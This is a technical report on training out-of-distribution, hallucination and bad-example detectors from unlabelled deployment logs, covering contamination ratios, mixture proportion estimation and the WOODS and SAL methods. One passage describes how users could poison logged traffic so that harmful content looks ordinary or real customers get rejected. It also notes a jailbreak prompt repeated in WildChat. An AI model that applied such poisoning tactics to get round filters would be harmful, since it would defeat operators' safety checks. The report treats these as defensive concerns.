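# Using unlabelled deployment data to improve the reliability of foundation models

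## What deployment data is and which failures it can help detect

Deployment data consists of the inputs a machine-learning model receives while people are using it, such as images, questions or documents, and the answers it gives. Many papers call it "wild data". It is attractive as training material because it accumulates without special effort and comes from the conditions in which the model has to work. But it is unlabelled. Most of it is ordinary, and nobody has marked the parts that are not.

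This report mainly concerns foundation models, large neural networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) calls a model reliable if it does its intended job accurately and consistently, including when conditions change. Most methods for using deployment data were developed on small image classifiers, though, and researchers moved to language models later.

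### Unknown inputs, false answers and bad training examples

A classifier trained to sort photographs into 100 categories of animals, plants, vehicles and so on can only answer with one of those categories, even when shown a picture of a house number, which fits none of them. It often gives its answer with high confidence. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, traces this to standard training, which minimises error on the training data and assumes that later inputs will come from the same source.

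Inputs that resemble the data a model was trained to handle are in-distribution (ID). Other inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), usually because they belong to a category the model never learned. A new category is a semantic shift, meaning a change in what the input is about, and the model should decline to answer. A covariate shift changes the input's form but not the correct answer, as when a known animal appears in a night-vision photograph, so the model should still answer.

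The field measures OOD detectors mainly by FPR95, the share of OOD inputs a detector accepts as familiar when its score threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. For example, if a threshold that accepts 950 of 1,000 ordinary photographs also accepts 846 of 1,000 photographs of house numbers, FPR95 is 84.6%. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) reports roughly this figure for the simplest detector, which uses the classifier's highest confidence as its score.

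AUROC, the other common measure, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random ID example scores higher than a random OOD example. With ID scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and OOD scores of 0.5 and 0.2, the ID example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 83%. A detector that guessed would get 50% on average. FPR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested two versions of their own method on photographs of places, and the version with the better FPR95 (29.58% against 37.90%) had the worse AUROC (90.60% against 91.22%).

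False answers are the language-model counterpart. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses "hallucination" for content that is factually wrong, self-contradictory or invented without a reliable basis. In its example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, responded to incomplete clinical notes with fluent prescriptions that a reader could not tell were made up from the wording alone.

Newer models know far more, but many still guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual questions that the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis updated in October 2026, includes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. For example, a model that got 60 of 100 questions right and had a rate of 59% would give about 24 wrong answers and decline or partially answer the other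 16. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra still ranks second among all tested models for accuracy on the same questions, so knowing more facts doesn't stop a model from guessing at the ones it lacks. High rates are not inevitable, since Gemini 4 Argon's is 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11%.

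A company that fine-tunes its assistant on last year's conversations might train the next model on bad examples, such as a reply that explains how to disable a gas alarm, or a pair of answers where the human rater clicked on the worse one by mistake. The idea of finding such examples by their effect on the model is older than the work on deployment data. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) cites Sever, a 2019 method from Diakonikolas and colleagues that scores training examples to remove outliers.

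### Why labels are the bottleneck

With enough labelled examples of each failure, detecting failures would be ordinary supervised learning, but such examples are hard to get. There is no limit to the things a classifier never learned, so no collection of OOD examples can cover them all. Labelling can also require an expert, such as a pharmacist to check a prescription. Problem examples are usually rare, too. If one in a hundred deployment examples is bad, a reviewer has to read about 10,000 to find 100.

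A developer can avoid the need for problem examples by training on ID data alone and hoping that unfamiliar inputs will get low scores. But training without outliers gives the detector little information about where the boundary should be. On the 100-category benchmark, Katz-Samuels and colleagues compared six such methods, whose average FPR95 over five sets of outlier images ranged from 59.63% to 79.94%. Du and colleagues later added newer methods to the comparison, and the best of those still had an FPR95 of 42.81%.

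Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a classifier to be unconfident on an auxiliary set of outliers that the developer gathers before deployment. It helps a lot when the set contains no ordinary examples and resembles the outliers that arrive in deployment. Removing the ordinary examples is slow, and the developer has to guess what the deployment outliers will look like.

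In the results of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, contamination of the auxiliary set hurts detection, but the set's resemblance to the test outliers seems to matter even more. Outlier exposure trained on a pure set of random images and tested on the same sort of images had an FPR95 of 44.29%. This rose to 75.33% when only 5% of the auxiliary set were random images and the rest were ordinary. When the test outliers were house numbers, the pure set of random images gave an FPR95 of 46.45%, whereas a matched set, with 10% house numbers and 90% ordinary photographs, gave 1.57%. Matched sets did better for four of the five outlier sets. The exception was photographs of places, where FPR95 was 55.66% with the pure set and 60.24% with the matched one. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in training length, and it favours the matched sets because their training and test outliers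 came from the same source. A deployer gets that advantage only if future unfamiliar inputs resemble past ones.

Even so, this is the basic case for deployment data. It is dirty, but it is the right dirt.

### The mixture

The standard description of such data comes from the statistician Peter Huber's work in 1964 and goes by the name of the Huber contamination model:

$$P_{\text{deployment}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{ordinary}} + \pi\,P_{\text{problem}}$$

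Here π, the contamination ratio, is the share of problem examples. Each example comes from the problem distribution with probability π and from the ordinary distribution otherwise. The developer sees the examples but doesn't know which distribution each one came from. The developer usually also has a reference set of examples known to be ordinary, such as the original training data.

All three failures fit into the same two slots:

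| Task | Ordinary | Problem | What labelling one example takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | inputs from categories the model learned | inputs from categories it never learned | someone who knows the full list of categories |
| Hallucination detection | truthful answers | false or invented answers | checking the answer against a source |
| Cleaning training data | harmless, correctly labelled examples | harmful or mistaken examples | reading the example and judging it |

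The equation lets a developer learn about a detector's mistakes without labelling anything. Suppose 100 of 1,000 deployment inputs are OOD, and the threshold accepts 95% of the reference set. Then about 855 of the 900 ordinary inputs should pass. If the detector accepts 863 inputs in total, roughly 8 of the 100 outliers got through, and FPR95 is about 8%. A developer who doesn't know π can't calculate FPR95, but can still compare two detectors. If both accept 95% of the reference set, the one that accepts fewer deployment inputs lets through fewer outliers.

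In practice the sample has to be much larger than this. The number of ordinary inputs that pass varies by chance by about 6.5 from one batch of 1,000 to the next, which is almost as large as the 8 that the developer is looking for. With 100,000 inputs, the developer is looking for 800 and the chance variation is about 65. The problem gets worse as π gets smaller.

The argument also assumes that the ordinary part of the deployment data is distributed like the reference set. If users switch to a new camera, fewer than 95% of the ordinary photographs may pass, which would make the count wrong without any visible sign. Covariate shift is a problem for the whole model. A night-vision photograph of a known animal doesn't come from the reference distribution but shouldn't be rejected either, and the equation has no third term for such inputs.

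### Score, split, train

Most methods that use this mixture follow the same steps. They give each unlabelled example a filtering score that estimates which part of the mixture it came from, and treat examples above a threshold as candidate outliers. They then train a classifier to tell the candidate outliers from the ordinary examples, and apply it to new inputs.

The split mislabels some examples. A natural threshold is the score that 95% of the reference set falls below. With 900 ordinary and 100 problem examples, about 45 ordinary ones will score above it. If 70 of the problem examples do too, there are 115 candidate outliers, and 39% of them are ordinary. The final classifier can still learn from these candidates if the ordinary ones have no consistent pattern of their own, because then only what the 70 problem examples share reliably sets the candidates apart. If the 45 ordinary ones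 are all photographs of one unusual breed of dog, the classifier will learn to reject that breed.

So the result depends mostly on the score, which requires turning each example into numbers. One option is the embedding, the vector (an ordered list of numbers, often thousands of them) by which a model represents an input or answer internally. Inputs that the model treats alike have embeddings that lie close together. Another option is the gradient, which gives, for each adjustable weight in the model or in one layer of it, how quickly the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly. By the end of training, the average gradient on familiar data is close to zero because training has already made the adjustments that would help. An unfamiliar input tends to give a larger gradient. Measuring error requires a label, so for unlabelled inputs Du and colleagues substitute the model's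 own prediction. This method can miss a wrong answer if the model is completely confident in it, because the error against the model's own prediction is then nearly zero, and so is the gradient.

Either way each example is now a vector, and there may be thousands of entries and no labels to say which ones matter. The top singular vector is a way of choosing. First subtract a reference point, such as the average over the reference set, so that typical ordinary examples sit near zero. Then look for the single direction along which the whole collection of vectors $z_i$ has the largest total squared projection:

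$$v = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_i \langle u, z_i\rangle^2$$

The filtering score of an example is its squared projection onto $v$, $\langle z_i, v\rangle^2$, where $v$ is the direction that maximises the sum of these scores. Suppose there are four examples in two dimensions, at (0.2, 0), (−0.1, 0.2), (0, −0.2) and (3, 4). The far point dominates the sum, so $v$ is almost exactly (0.6, 0.8), the direction of that point. Its score is 25 and the other three score below 0.03, so the outlier can be identified without labels.

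This works because the outlier was far out and the others were tightly bunched. Suppose instead that 900 ordinary examples spread along one direction, at a typical distance of 2 from zero, and 100 outliers lie at a distance of 5 along another. The ordinary examples contribute 900 × 4 = 3,600 to the sum along their direction, and the outliers contribute 100 × 25 = 2,500 along theirs. The top singular vector therefore follows the ordinary examples, and the score picks out the most extreme of those instead of the outliers. The method is less reliable when problems are rare or ordinary data is varied, and both may well be true in a real deployment.

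### From image classifiers to language models

Katz-Samuels and colleagues set up the problem in its present form in 2022 with WOODS, a method that trains the detector, without explicitly splitting the data, to accept as few deployment inputs as possible while still accepting nearly all ID ones. Du and colleagues added the filtering step in SAL (Separate And Learn), and reduced the average FPR95 on the 100-category benchmark from 7.80% to 1.88%. In both cases the researchers made the "deployment" data by mixing two public image collections, with π set to 0.1 for the main comparison, so the mixture model was true by construction.

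*HaloScope* (2024) applied the same approach to language models, using a model's own answers as the unlabelled examples and computing the score from their embeddings. Du treats this work, SAL and the detection of malicious prompts as parts of one programme. The mixture model has changed little, and *LoD* (2025), another method for OOD images, uses the same equation. It is less clear how well a detector works on new data that no longer resembles the data it was trained on, which *HaloScope* leaves as a question for future research.

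## Collecting deployment data and estimating how much of it is unfamiliar

### What to log and what to hold back

For each request, the developer should log the input, the answer, the time, the exact model version and a hashed identifier for the user. The model version matters because an update can change the answers. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) published about a million ChatGPT conversations in *WildChat* and found that the share of toxic answers dropped sharply after OpenAI updated the model in June 2023. Pooling the answers from before and after that update would give a single contamination ratio (π) for two different versions of the model.

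The embeddings come from the model's internal activations, which only someone who runs the model can see. A developer who keeps the text and the weights does not need to store the embeddings, because running the same text through the same model again gives practically the same numbers. Storing them for one layer also takes little space. An embedding of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes about 8 kilobytes, so a million examples take about 8 gigabytes. A developer who rents the model from another company usually has to run the logged text through an open model instead.

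Most services have too much traffic to keep or study all of it. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) sampled about 1,000 random conversations per day from six months of Microsoft's Bing Copilot traffic. A daily quota makes change easy to see, but it overweights quiet days, so an estimate of π for the whole period has to weight each day by its traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson also sampled about 250 users for each number of active days, because heavy users are rare and behave differently. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks over the period, mostly because new users arrived with different habits. Existing users hardly changed, so following only a fixed group of them would have missed most of the fall.

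The reference set should consist of ordinary examples held out of training. Models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on, so a detector flags a smaller share of those than of new ordinary inputs. If the reference set contained training examples, this difference would be mistaken for outliers in the deployment data.

The developer should also reserve some later traffic for testing, and keep all copies of an input together in either the training set or the test set. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, were repeated word for word in January 2025. Splitting by date alone would therefore put some of the training data in the test set.

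### Simulated mixtures and real traffic

Research on OOD detection rarely starts from a log like this. Katz-Samuels and colleagues took the 50,000 training images of the 100-category benchmark, trained the classifier on half of them and used the other half as the ordinary part of the simulated deployment data. They then added images from another collection until these made up the chosen fraction π of the data, from 5% to 100%. Most later papers copied this method because it gives a known right answer for every image.

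However, the experimenter chooses π, the unfamiliar share of the data. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) used 50% instead of the earlier 10%, so its headline results are not comparable with those of Du and colleagues. It would also be unusual for half of a deployment's traffic to be unfamiliar. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tuned their method on known outliers, which a deployer would have only after labelling some data.

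Simulated outliers usually come from one source, whereas real ones come in many kinds at once. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) released a million conversations with 25 language models and sorted the prompts from 100,000 of them into 20 topics. Three topics were unsafe content, and two contained many prompts built from the same template, probably submitted by scripts. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing such logs, also shows clusters specific to each collection, such as prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat. This variety is a problem for any method that relies on the top singular vector, which is a single direction. If the 100 outliers in the earlier example were split evenly into ten kinds in ten perpendicular directions, each kind would contribute only 250 to the sum of squares along its direction, against 3,600 for the ordinary examples.

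Near-duplicates distort the sum in a similar way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that removing exact and near copies from 197,217 Arena conversations eliminated 20.14% of the prompts on average and up to 26.5% in a single month. A harmless translation template at distance 2 from the reference point, repeated 1,000 times, would add 4,000 to the sum, more than all of the outliers in the example. It makes sense to remove copies before training but to keep them when estimating π, because π is a share of the traffic as it arrives, copies included.

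Real traffic also changes over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of Arena traffic in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A reference set collected in April 2023 would make many ordinary questions from later traffic look unfamiliar because they are in Russian.

Abbas and colleagues point out another difference. They write that the methods of Katz-Samuels and colleagues and of Du and colleagues assume a fixed ratio of ordinary examples to outliers in every training batch (batch-level mixing). In a real log, the outliers are scattered over the whole dataset (dataset-level mixing), and nobody can put a set number of them into each batch without knowing which examples they are. With π at 10%, a random batch of 128 contains about 13 outliers, give or take 3 or 4, so fixing the ratio probably makes little difference. With π at 1%, more than a quarter of the batches contain none. Without shuffling,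 the number per batch would vary even more, since unfamiliar inputs often arrive in bursts. The algorithm that Katz-Samuels and colleagues print draws each batch at random from the deployment data, so the fixed ratio presumably comes from their code and is not essential to the method.

Public chat logs are more realistic than mixed benchmarks, but they can't replace a developer's own traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson found that, among users active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot. WildChat's users reached the chatbot through Hugging Face, a site for machine-learning developers, and didn't need an account, which Zhao and colleagues think may have attracted more toxic content. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes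 the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models.

These differences have a large effect on π. Zhao and colleagues ran the same OpenAI moderation tool over several collections. It flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16% in ShareGPT, which contains conversations that ChatGPT users posted online.

### Estimating π

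Suppose a detector flags 5% of held-out ID data and 12% of deployment data. Write $f$ for the share of ordinary inputs it flags, $r$ for the share of outliers it catches and $q$ for the share of all traffic it flags. Flagged traffic consists of ordinary inputs flagged by mistake and outliers caught, so

$$q = (1-\pi)f + \pi r, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

The fraction of outliers the detector catches, $r$, is at most 1, so the smallest possible π is (0.12 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about 7.4%. If a small labelled sample shows that the detector catches 80% of outliers, π is 0.07/0.75, or about 9.3%. The standard error of the lower bound is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 examples in each set and about 0.4 with 10,000.

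Collecting more data doesn't correct the estimate if ordinary traffic no longer matches the held-out set. Suppose a detector flags 12% of all deployment inputs and 80% of unfamiliar ones, and a new writing style has raised the share of ordinary inputs it flags from 5% to 8%. The true unfamiliar share π is then (0.12 − 0.08)/(0.80 − 0.08), or about 5.6%, but a developer who still uses the 5% false-positive rate will report 9.3%.

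Reading 100 flagged examples is enough to tell whether the true figure is 9.3% or 5.6%. About 62% of the flagged examples should be real outliers if it is 9.3%, but only 37% if it is 5.6%.

Estimating $r$ takes more labelling, because reviewers also have to read examples that the detector did not flag. Labelling 1,000 random examples would turn up about 93 outliers, which gives $r$ to within about 4 points and π directly to within 0.9 points (one standard error each). Labelling 250 flagged and 750 unflagged examples instead, and weighting the results by each group's share of traffic (12% and 88%), reduces the standard error on π to 0.6 points. Random sampling would need about 2,400 labels to match that.

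Leaving out the sampling weights can badly distort an estimate. When Hicke and Tomlinson compared a language model's labels with those of two human annotators on a stratified sample, the model agreed with them on 52% and 39% of the examples. After reweighting to match real traffic, the estimates were 72% and 81%. Benchmark samples can be skewed too. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) picked questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the correct one, to get more hallucinations for their labelling budget. The 35% rate in their dataset therefore isn't an estimate of how often models hallucinate.

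Labels also contain mistakes, and these matter most when outliers are rare. If π is 1% and reviewers wrongly mark 2% of ordinary examples as problems, the estimate will be about 3%. Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per example. That seems excessive for a first estimate of π, but collecting two labels for each example marked as a problem would remove many of the errors.

A second detector can show how much the first one misses. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity detectors over WildChat's user messages. One flagged 8.12% and the other 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both, and manual checks showed that most of the messages flagged by just one were toxic. If the detectors' misses were independent and neither raised false alarms, the true share would be 8.12 × 6.05 / 3.73, or about 13%. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, so 13% is a rough estimate, but it suggests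 that one detector's flag rate can understate π.

### Mixture proportion estimation and positive-unlabelled learning

Statisticians have long studied this problem as mixture proportion estimation, which is one half of positive-unlabelled (PU) learning. *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin, 2018) defines PU learning as classifying an unlabelled sample from two classes, given another sample from only one of them. "Positive" means the known class, so here the positives are the ordinary examples. The share of positives in the unlabelled data is usually called α, which equals 1 − π.

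Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, estimate α as a ratio. They train a classifier to tell the known sample from the unlabelled one, choose a score threshold $c$ and divide the share of unlabelled examples above it by the share of known examples above it:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{q_u(c)}{q_p(c)} \approx \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{q_n(c)}{q_p(c)}$$

Here $q_u$, $q_p$ and $q_n$ are the shares of unlabelled, known and outlying examples that score above $c$. In the example, the detector accepts 88% of the traffic and 95% of the held-out data. Their ratio is 0.926, which again gives 7.4% for π.

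The last term in the equation is the error caused by accepted outliers, and a stricter threshold reduces it. Suppose the developer accepts only the most typical half of the held-out data, and 45.5% of the traffic passes the same threshold. The ratio falls to 0.91 and the lower bound on π rises to 9%, without any labelled outliers. But if the threshold accepts only 1% of 10,000 examples, the estimate uses only about 100 examples from each set and is too noisy to be useful. Garg and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises an upper confidence bound on the ratio. They prove that the estimate converges to the true α if some threshold accepts a sizeable fraction of ordinary examples and no outliers, which they call the "pure positive bin" condition.

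Without a condition like this, no amount of data can identify π. Any ordinary-looking part of the traffic could be outliers that look exactly like ordinary examples, so the data is always compatible with a larger π. This matters little in practice when the outliers are photographs of house numbers, but it is a more serious problem when they are false answers, because the model may be unable to distinguish some of them from true ones.

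In experiments where half of the unlabelled data was positive, the estimate of α from Garg and colleagues' full method was off by 0.8 percentage points on film reviews. On small photographs, it was off by 2.6 points with a standard image network and 22.5 with a simpler one. If the error stayed the same size, even 2.6 points would be too much for a deployment in which π is 2%.

A large network can distort the estimate by memorising individual unlabelled examples, including ordinary ones, and confidently putting them in the wrong class. Garg and colleagues therefore compute the ratio on examples held out from both samples. During training, they repeatedly set aside the α share of unlabelled examples that look most ordinary and treat only the rest as outliers. On the photographs, this reached 82.7% accuracy, against 77.2% for the best older method, which they had given the true α. *DEDPUL* (Ivanov,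 2019) instead adjusts the scores of an already trained classifier and estimates the proportion at the same time.

PU learning is similar to the score, split and train routine for deployment data. The main difference, as Abbas and colleagues note, is that PU methods only separate the two groups, while an OOD detector usually has to work alongside a classifier that sorts the ordinary inputs into categories.

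### Consent, manipulation and the model's own refusals

Whether a developer may use deployment data depends on what users agreed to. Zheng and colleagues relied on their website's terms of use. Zhao and colleagues showed users an agreement and then a second window that asked specifically about publication, and gave them free access to ChatGPT in return. Asking clearly is better for users, but it limits the data to people who said yes.

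People who consent to share their conversations still need protection if they typed in something private. Before releasing WildChat, Zhao and colleagues removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, and hashed the IP addresses. Hashing hides an address but still lets others link the conversations that came from it, which is how Hicke and Tomlinson studied WildChat users over time. Microsoft kept its Copilot data private and reported only averages over more than 200 users.

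If scrubbing replaces names with placeholders in the traffic but not in the reference set, ordinary conversations will look unusual, so both need to be scrubbed the same way. Stored activations need the same protection as the text, since they may retain what scrubbing removed.

Users can also mislead the detector on purpose. To get a certain kind of content through, someone could send it thousands of times in harmless-looking forms, so that it looks like ordinary traffic when the developer next refreshes the reference set. A competitor could flood a service with odd but legitimate requests, which would become candidate outliers and cause the new detector to reject real customers.

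Limiting how much each user contributes helps keep a few sources from having too much influence on the data. One jailbreak prompt, a text meant to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, appears 3,903 times in WildChat but came from only 211 users, so keeping one copy per user would remove about 95% of the copies. Hicke and Tomlinson filtered out addresses with suspiciously many conversations or locations. This removed 3,099 addresses, under 0.2% of the total, but 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the data. Most of these addresses were probably shared networks or scripts, not attackers. Caps are less effective when a service requires no account, because an attacker can switch addresses.

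The model's own behaviour also affects what the log contains. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) finds that the way people phrase requests settles within their first three to five conversations. Someone whose early questions were refused may therefore never ask that sort of question again, and the log will then understate demand for it.

Analysts sometimes remove refusals from the data. The WildChat analysis in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) leaves out conversations that ended in an immediate refusal, because there was no exchange to analyse. This is reasonable for studying how conversations go wrong, but it would remove many of the unfamiliar inputs from a sample meant for estimating π.

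An existing detector has the same effect. If the detector in the example rejects everything it flags and the developer logs only the inputs that get through, π in the log falls from 9.3% to about 2.1%, and the remaining outliers are those the detector missed. A new detector trained on that log alone would have no obvious outliers to learn from. The developer should therefore log inputs before any filter or refusal acts on them.

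## Training an out-of-distribution detector from unlabelled inputs

A developer who has logged unfiltered inputs, set aside a reference set and roughly estimated π can train a detector. Most of the logged inputs are ordinary, so a classifier that treated them all as outliers would learn to reject ordinary inputs too. To avoid this, WOODS limits how many ordinary inputs the detector may reject. The later methods SAL, Medix and LoD first pick out the likely outliers and then train on those.

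Almost all the evidence comes from one experiment, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues designed and later groups repeated. The ordinary images come from CIFAR-100, the 100-category benchmark used in earlier sections. The classifier is Wide ResNet-40-2, a 40-layer image network that is small by present standards. The five sets of outliers are house numbers, photographs of places, close-ups of textures, and two versions, one cropped and one shrunk, of a collection of scenes such as bedrooms and churches. For each set, the researchers build a separate mixture with π at 0.1, train a detector on it, and test on other images from the same set. These are seen-outlier tests, which make any method that learns from deployment data look better than it would on unfamiliar outliers.

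### WOODS: a limit on rejected ordinary inputs

WOODS trains a classifier $f$, which sorts inputs into the known categories, together with a detector $g$, which marks each input "in" or "out". With $m$ deployment inputs $\tilde x_i$ and $n$ labelled ordinary inputs $(x_j, y_j)$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{g_\theta(\tilde x_i)=\text{in}\}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{g_\theta(x_j)=\text{out}\}\le\alpha,\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{f_\theta(x_j)\ne y_j\}\le\tau.$$

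The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The detector should accept as few deployment inputs as possible while rejecting at most a share α of the labelled inputs, and the classifier should misclassify at most a share τ of the labelled inputs.

The objective relies on the first section's point that, when the share of ordinary inputs accepted is fixed, accepting fewer deployment inputs means accepting fewer outliers. With π at 0.1 and α at 0.05, a detector that accepts 80% of outliers accepts 93.5% of deployment inputs, and one that accepts 8% of outliers accepts 86.3%. This tenfold reduction in accepted outliers lowers the objective by about 7 percentage points. With π at 0.01, the same reduction would lower it by about 0.7 points, a change that training noise can easily hide.

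Gradient training can't use counts, because a count jumps from one whole number to the next. Katz-Samuels and colleagues replace each count with a smooth curve based on the energy score,

$$E_\theta(x) = -\log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)},$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the network's score for category $j$. High scores make the energy strongly negative. Training pushes labelled inputs below zero and deployment inputs above it. With 100 categories and equal scores, the energy is positive only if every score is below about −4.6, so the network has to learn to give unfamiliar inputs no support for any category. The smooth stand-in for "accepted" is $1/(1+e^{wE})$ and the one for "rejected" is $1/(1+e^{-wE})$, with a learned slope $w$. (The original paper prints the exponents with the opposite signs, which comes to the same thing if the learned slope is negative.)

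To enforce the two limits, WOODS uses the augmented Lagrangian method, a technique from 1969 that turns each limit into an adjustable penalty. If $c$ is the amount by which the network exceeds a limit, the penalty is

$$\psi_\beta(c,\lambda)=\begin{cases}\lambda c+\tfrac{\beta}{2}c^2 & \text{if } \beta c+\lambda\ge 0,\\[2pt] -\lambda^2/(2\beta) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With λ at 0.2 and β at 1, exceeding the limit by 0.1 adds 0.025 to the loss. When the network is 0.3 below the limit, the penalty is constant, so it doesn't affect training. After each pass through the data, the algorithm raises λ in proportion to any remaining excess, and multiplies β by 1.1 or 1.5 if the excess is above 0.05. Katz-Samuels and colleagues set α to 0.05 and τ to twice the loss of the trained classifier they started from.

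Outlier exposure has no such limits, so training with it on a mixture that is 90% ordinary images lowers the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images. That accuracy was 71.65%, compared with 74.79% for WOODS and 75.96% for the same network trained normally.

WOODS has two versions, and later papers mostly quote the better result without distinguishing them. The energy version has an average FPR95 of 11.53%. WOODS-alt, which replaces the energy score with a small separate network that takes the embedding as input, reaches 7.80%. The energy score is a usable detector before any training on deployment data, whereas the separate network has to be trained from scratch. Katz-Samuels and colleagues therefore expect the energy version to cope better when the outliers change.

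An appendix describes how to tune the settings without known outliers, by applying the first section's comparison of acceptance counts to held-out data. The same approach would work for any of the methods below.

### SAL: filter first, then train

SAL, from Du and colleagues, removes as many ordinary inputs from the mixture as it can before training the detector. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Train the classifier on the labelled ordinary data in the usual way.
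2. For each labelled example, calculate the gradient of the loss at its true label. The average of these gradients, $\bar\nabla$, is the reference point.
3. For each deployment input, treat the classifier's predicted category $\hat y_i$ as if it were the true label, calculate the gradient, and subtract $\bar\nabla$.
4. Find the top singular vector $v$ of the resulting vectors.
5. Project each vector onto $v$ and square the result, which gives the filtering score $\tau_i = \langle \nabla\ell(\tilde x_i,\hat y_i)-\bar\nabla,\ v\rangle^2$.
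6. Set the threshold so that 95% of the labelled data scores below it. The deployment inputs above it are the candidate outliers.
7. Train a binary classifier to tell the candidate outliers from the labelled data.

Du and colleagues calculate gradients for the weights of a single layer near the output, which earlier work had found to be the most informative. The layer that turns an embedding into category scores shows why gradients separate familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Its gradient for one input is the embedding multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. If the classifier gives a familiar dog the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) over three categories, the difference from the predicted label is (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01), which has length 0.024. An unfamiliar animal with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which is about 25 times as long.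 If the embeddings are alike and both gradients lie along $v$, the squared projections onto $v$ differ by a factor of about 600.

In the last step, Du and colleagues add one linear layer to the trained classifier and fine-tune the whole network for another 100 passes through the data. They add a binary loss to the ordinary classification loss and give it ten times the weight. The binary loss averages over the labelled examples and the candidate outliers separately, so a few thousand candidates together have as much influence as 25,000 labelled images.

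### Results on the common benchmark

The table averages results over the five outlier sets, with π at 0.1. KNN+ and ASH use only ordinary data. KNN+ measures how far an input's embedding is from the nearest labelled ones, and ASH simplifies the network's activations before scoring.

| Method | Data used | FPR95 | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN+ | labelled ordinary data | 46.40% | 73.78% |
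| ASH | labelled ordinary data | 42.81% | 75.96% |
| Outlier exposure | also the mixture | 18.89% | 71.65% |
| WOODS, energy version | also the mixture | 11.53% | 74.79% |
| WOODS-alt | also the mixture | 7.80% | 75.22% |
| SAL | also the mixture | 1.88% | 73.71% |

Du and colleagues measure SAL's gain against KNN+, although ASH was slightly better. Against either baseline, the mixture removes most of the errors. Most of SAL's advantage over WOODS comes from one set of outliers, photographs of places, where FPR95 fell from 29.58% to 3.53%. That drop accounts for about 5.2 of the 5.9 points between the two methods' averages. On house numbers and both sets of scenes, WOODS-alt was already at 0.12% or below, so a developer whose outliers are as obvious as house numbers would gain nothing noticeable by switching to SAL.

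However, SAL is 1.5 points less accurate than WOODS-alt on ordinary images. Du and colleagues attribute SAL's lower accuracy to its having 25,000 labelled images, while the methods without a mixture had 50,000. That doesn't explain the difference from WOODS, which also used half of the images for the mixture, though it started from a classifier already trained on CIFAR-100. The gap is also uncertain, because the reported spread in SAL's accuracy is 0.78 points.

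If the gap is real, then out of 10,000 inputs with π at 0.1, WOODS-alt accepts 78 outliers and SAL accepts 19, but SAL misclassifies about 136 more of the 9,000 ordinary images. SAL is then the better choice only if accepting an outlier is at least 2.3 times as harmful as misclassifying an ordinary image, which is more plausible for a medical scanner than for a photo album.

SAL's advantage over WOODS holds at other values of π. At 0.05, SAL's average is 2.8% and WOODS' is 9.3%, and at 0.5 they are 1.4% and 6.7%. None of these papers tested a π below 0.05. Changing the network matters more for SAL. Its average was 1.61% with ResNet-34 but 5.13% with the smaller ResNet-18, where WOODS averaged 11.59%.

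### Which steps of SAL matter

Du and colleagues also changed or removed SAL's steps one at a time. The table shows FPR95 on three of the outlier sets and the average over all five.

| Version of SAL | House numbers | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.07% | 3.53% | 5.73% | 1.88% |
| GradNorm as the filtering score | 1.08% | 62.07% | 50.39% | 23.84% |
| Filtering score alone, no classifier | 39.75% | 35.94% | 36.38% | 33.58% |
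| Random labels in step 3 | 39.36% | 77.98% | 54.86% | 57.39% |
| Single singular vector for all categories | 0.12% | 3.27% | 5.18% | 1.73% |
| Inputs below the threshold added as ordinary data | 1.23% | 2.62% | 4.71% | 1.72% |

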